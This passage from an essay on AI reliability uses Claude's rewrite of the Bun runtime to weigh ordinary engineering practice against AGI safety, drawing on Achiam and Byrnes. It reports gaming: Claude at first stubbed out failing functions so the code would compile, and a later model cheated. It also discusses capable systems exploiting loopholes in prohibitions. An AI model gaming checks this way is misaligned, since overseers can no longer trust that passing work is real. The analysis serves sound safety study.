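He also began with a small step, translating three files before the other 1,445.

The tests were probably the most important of these. They were written in TypeScript, not Zig, so they applied to the new version unchanged. The programmer Simon Willison points out that they could therefore serve as a conformance suite, a set of checks that any correct version must pass. They had grown alongside a product that Sumner began in 2021, and many of them presumably record faults that users had run into. The project therefore drew on years of service experience, which a new design would not have had.

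The checks also showed some of the weaknesses that appear when an optimizer faces a test. When asked to make the code compile, Claude at first put empty stand-ins in place of functions that caused errors. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and he says the problem stopped within hours. But the reviewers were copies of the same model. If two reviewers each miss one bug in ten, one bug in 100 gets past both when their misses are independent, but one in ten does when they share the same blind spot.

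The rewrite fixed 128 bugs in the old version but is known to have broken 19 things that used to work. Sumner says his team has since fixed all 19. In one case, a placeholder number cut how many long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. The tests did not catch it, but real projects hit the new limit. This is a small software example of the failure Sibly and Walker described, in which something unimportant at one scale becomes decisive at a larger one.

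The AI wrote the code in 11 days, but Sumner released it more slowly. He merged it on May 14, and in July the official version was still available only as a trial, so the trial period lasted at least eight weeks. Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, had used the code since June 17. Users can also usually recover from a fault in Bun by returning to the previous version.

### Whether ordinary engineering practice is enough

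Joshua Achiam of OpenAI has argued that AI safety should take over the best practices of other engineering professions, and that if it does, "we'll get there". He has called for detailed written specifications, perhaps hundreds of pages long, that state how an AI system should behave in each kind of application and how much error is acceptable. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who worked at an engineering research firm from 2015 to 2021, answers him in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*

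Byrnes's former colleagues built parts for missile guidance systems and for a probe that flew into the sun's outer atmosphere. They knew exactly what each part had to do and in what conditions. They had models that connected the tolerances of components to the performance of the whole, and they designed tests whose measurements they could compare with those models, not just tests that gave a pass or a fail. Nobody could try out the solar probe's component in the sun's atmosphere beforehand, so they relied on deep understanding instead of service experience, and the component worked the first time.

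Byrnes doesn't think anyone can write such a specification for artificial general intelligence (AGI). His example is an AI system that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did. In 1994 nobody could have specified how to run a cloud computing business, because no such business existed. The value of such a system would come from doing things that nobody had thought of. Byrnes still calls these engineering practices "the bare minimum" for anything that has to work the first time in a new situation, but says he does not know how to apply them to AGI.

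The Bun rewrite supports Achiam's view, but only for work that can be specified in advance. It worked because Claude had to reproduce known behavior, which existing tests already specified precisely. Byrnes's imagined company has no such tests. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much of the work that people will give to AI can be specified in advance.

Byrnes rejects the idea that we could specify only what an AI system must not do, rather than everything it should do. He argues that a capable system will find loopholes in any list of prohibitions, and that a general command to respect the spirit of the law is no easier to engineer than a command to avoid doing bad things. This objection is strong against rules written in words but weaker against a limit such as a prepaid card, which has no wording to reinterpret.

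Byrnes also considers the reply that AI will improve gradually, so developers can test and correct each version. He compares this to checking whether a nuclear weapon would ignite the atmosphere by first testing one with a tenth of its yield, then two tenths, and so on. The tests would go well until one ignited the atmosphere. He thinks safe tests differ too much from millions of fast AI systems acting freely in the world to show whether those systems would be safe, however slowly developers proceed.

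The comparison describes a sudden failure with no warning, which is also where stepwise flight testing fails. It is uncertain whether AI would fail this way. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was visible before its release, so misbehavior has given some warning so far, but a later model may hide it better.

### Faster experience and deliberate delay

Copies of an AI agent can build up a service record far faster than bridges can. If 10,000 copies each complete one task an hour, they complete 240,000 a day, and one day without a failure puts the failure rate below 1 in 80,000 tasks. Two weeks without one would put it below 1 in a million. For failures that show up immediately and in ordinary use, this largely resolves the worry about short service records, even if developers release a new version every month.

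Speed helps much less with failures that take time to develop. The American bridges in the survey failed after an average of 52.5 years, so watching 1,000 new bridges for three years would provide 3,000 bridge-years of data but almost no information about how bridges fail in old age. Similarly, an agent's records may degrade over months, or people may gradually stop checking its work. Identical copies also share their flaws, so a change in the world that makes one fail may make all 10,000 fail on the same day.

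A commenter on Byrnes's essay who has worked on high-reliability computer systems suggests that if 99.9 percent of copies behave well, the problem resembles building a dependable system from undependable parts, or a dependable institution from fallible people. This works to the extent that the copies fail independently. Another commenter would aim for very high reliability on narrow tasks, such as making a model resist a particular kind of attack 99.99 percent of the time. Byrnes replies that a car can be that reliable on a warm, dry track and still fail in cold rain.

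Simulation and automated inspection also speed up testing. Bun's parsers, for example, were run on 100 billion artificial inputs. But these runs aren't comparable trials under the 3 ÷ *n* rule, because the inputs don't occur in the proportions that users produce and they tested only the parsers, while the filename problem appeared in real projects.

Developers can also slow deployment on purpose. If a flaw makes an agent fail once in 1,000 tasks, a trial of 3,000 tasks has a 95 percent chance of revealing it and would produce about three failures on average. If the developer instead released the agent immediately to users who give it a million tasks a day, it would fail about 1,000 times on the first day. A developer could therefore require each version to complete a set number of tasks in limited use before wider release, and choose that number based on the failure rate it is willing to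 accept.

Such a delay is harder to keep than one imposed by building in steel and concrete, because a company can cancel it. Another commenter on the essay, who worked on large cloud computing systems, expects competition to prevent any serious slowdown for safety, and adds that beyond about 99.9 percent, each further gain in reliability costs far more than the last. Bun's eight weeks of trial use did little harm because users could keep running the old version. A company that expects a rival to release first would lose much more by waiting eight weeks.
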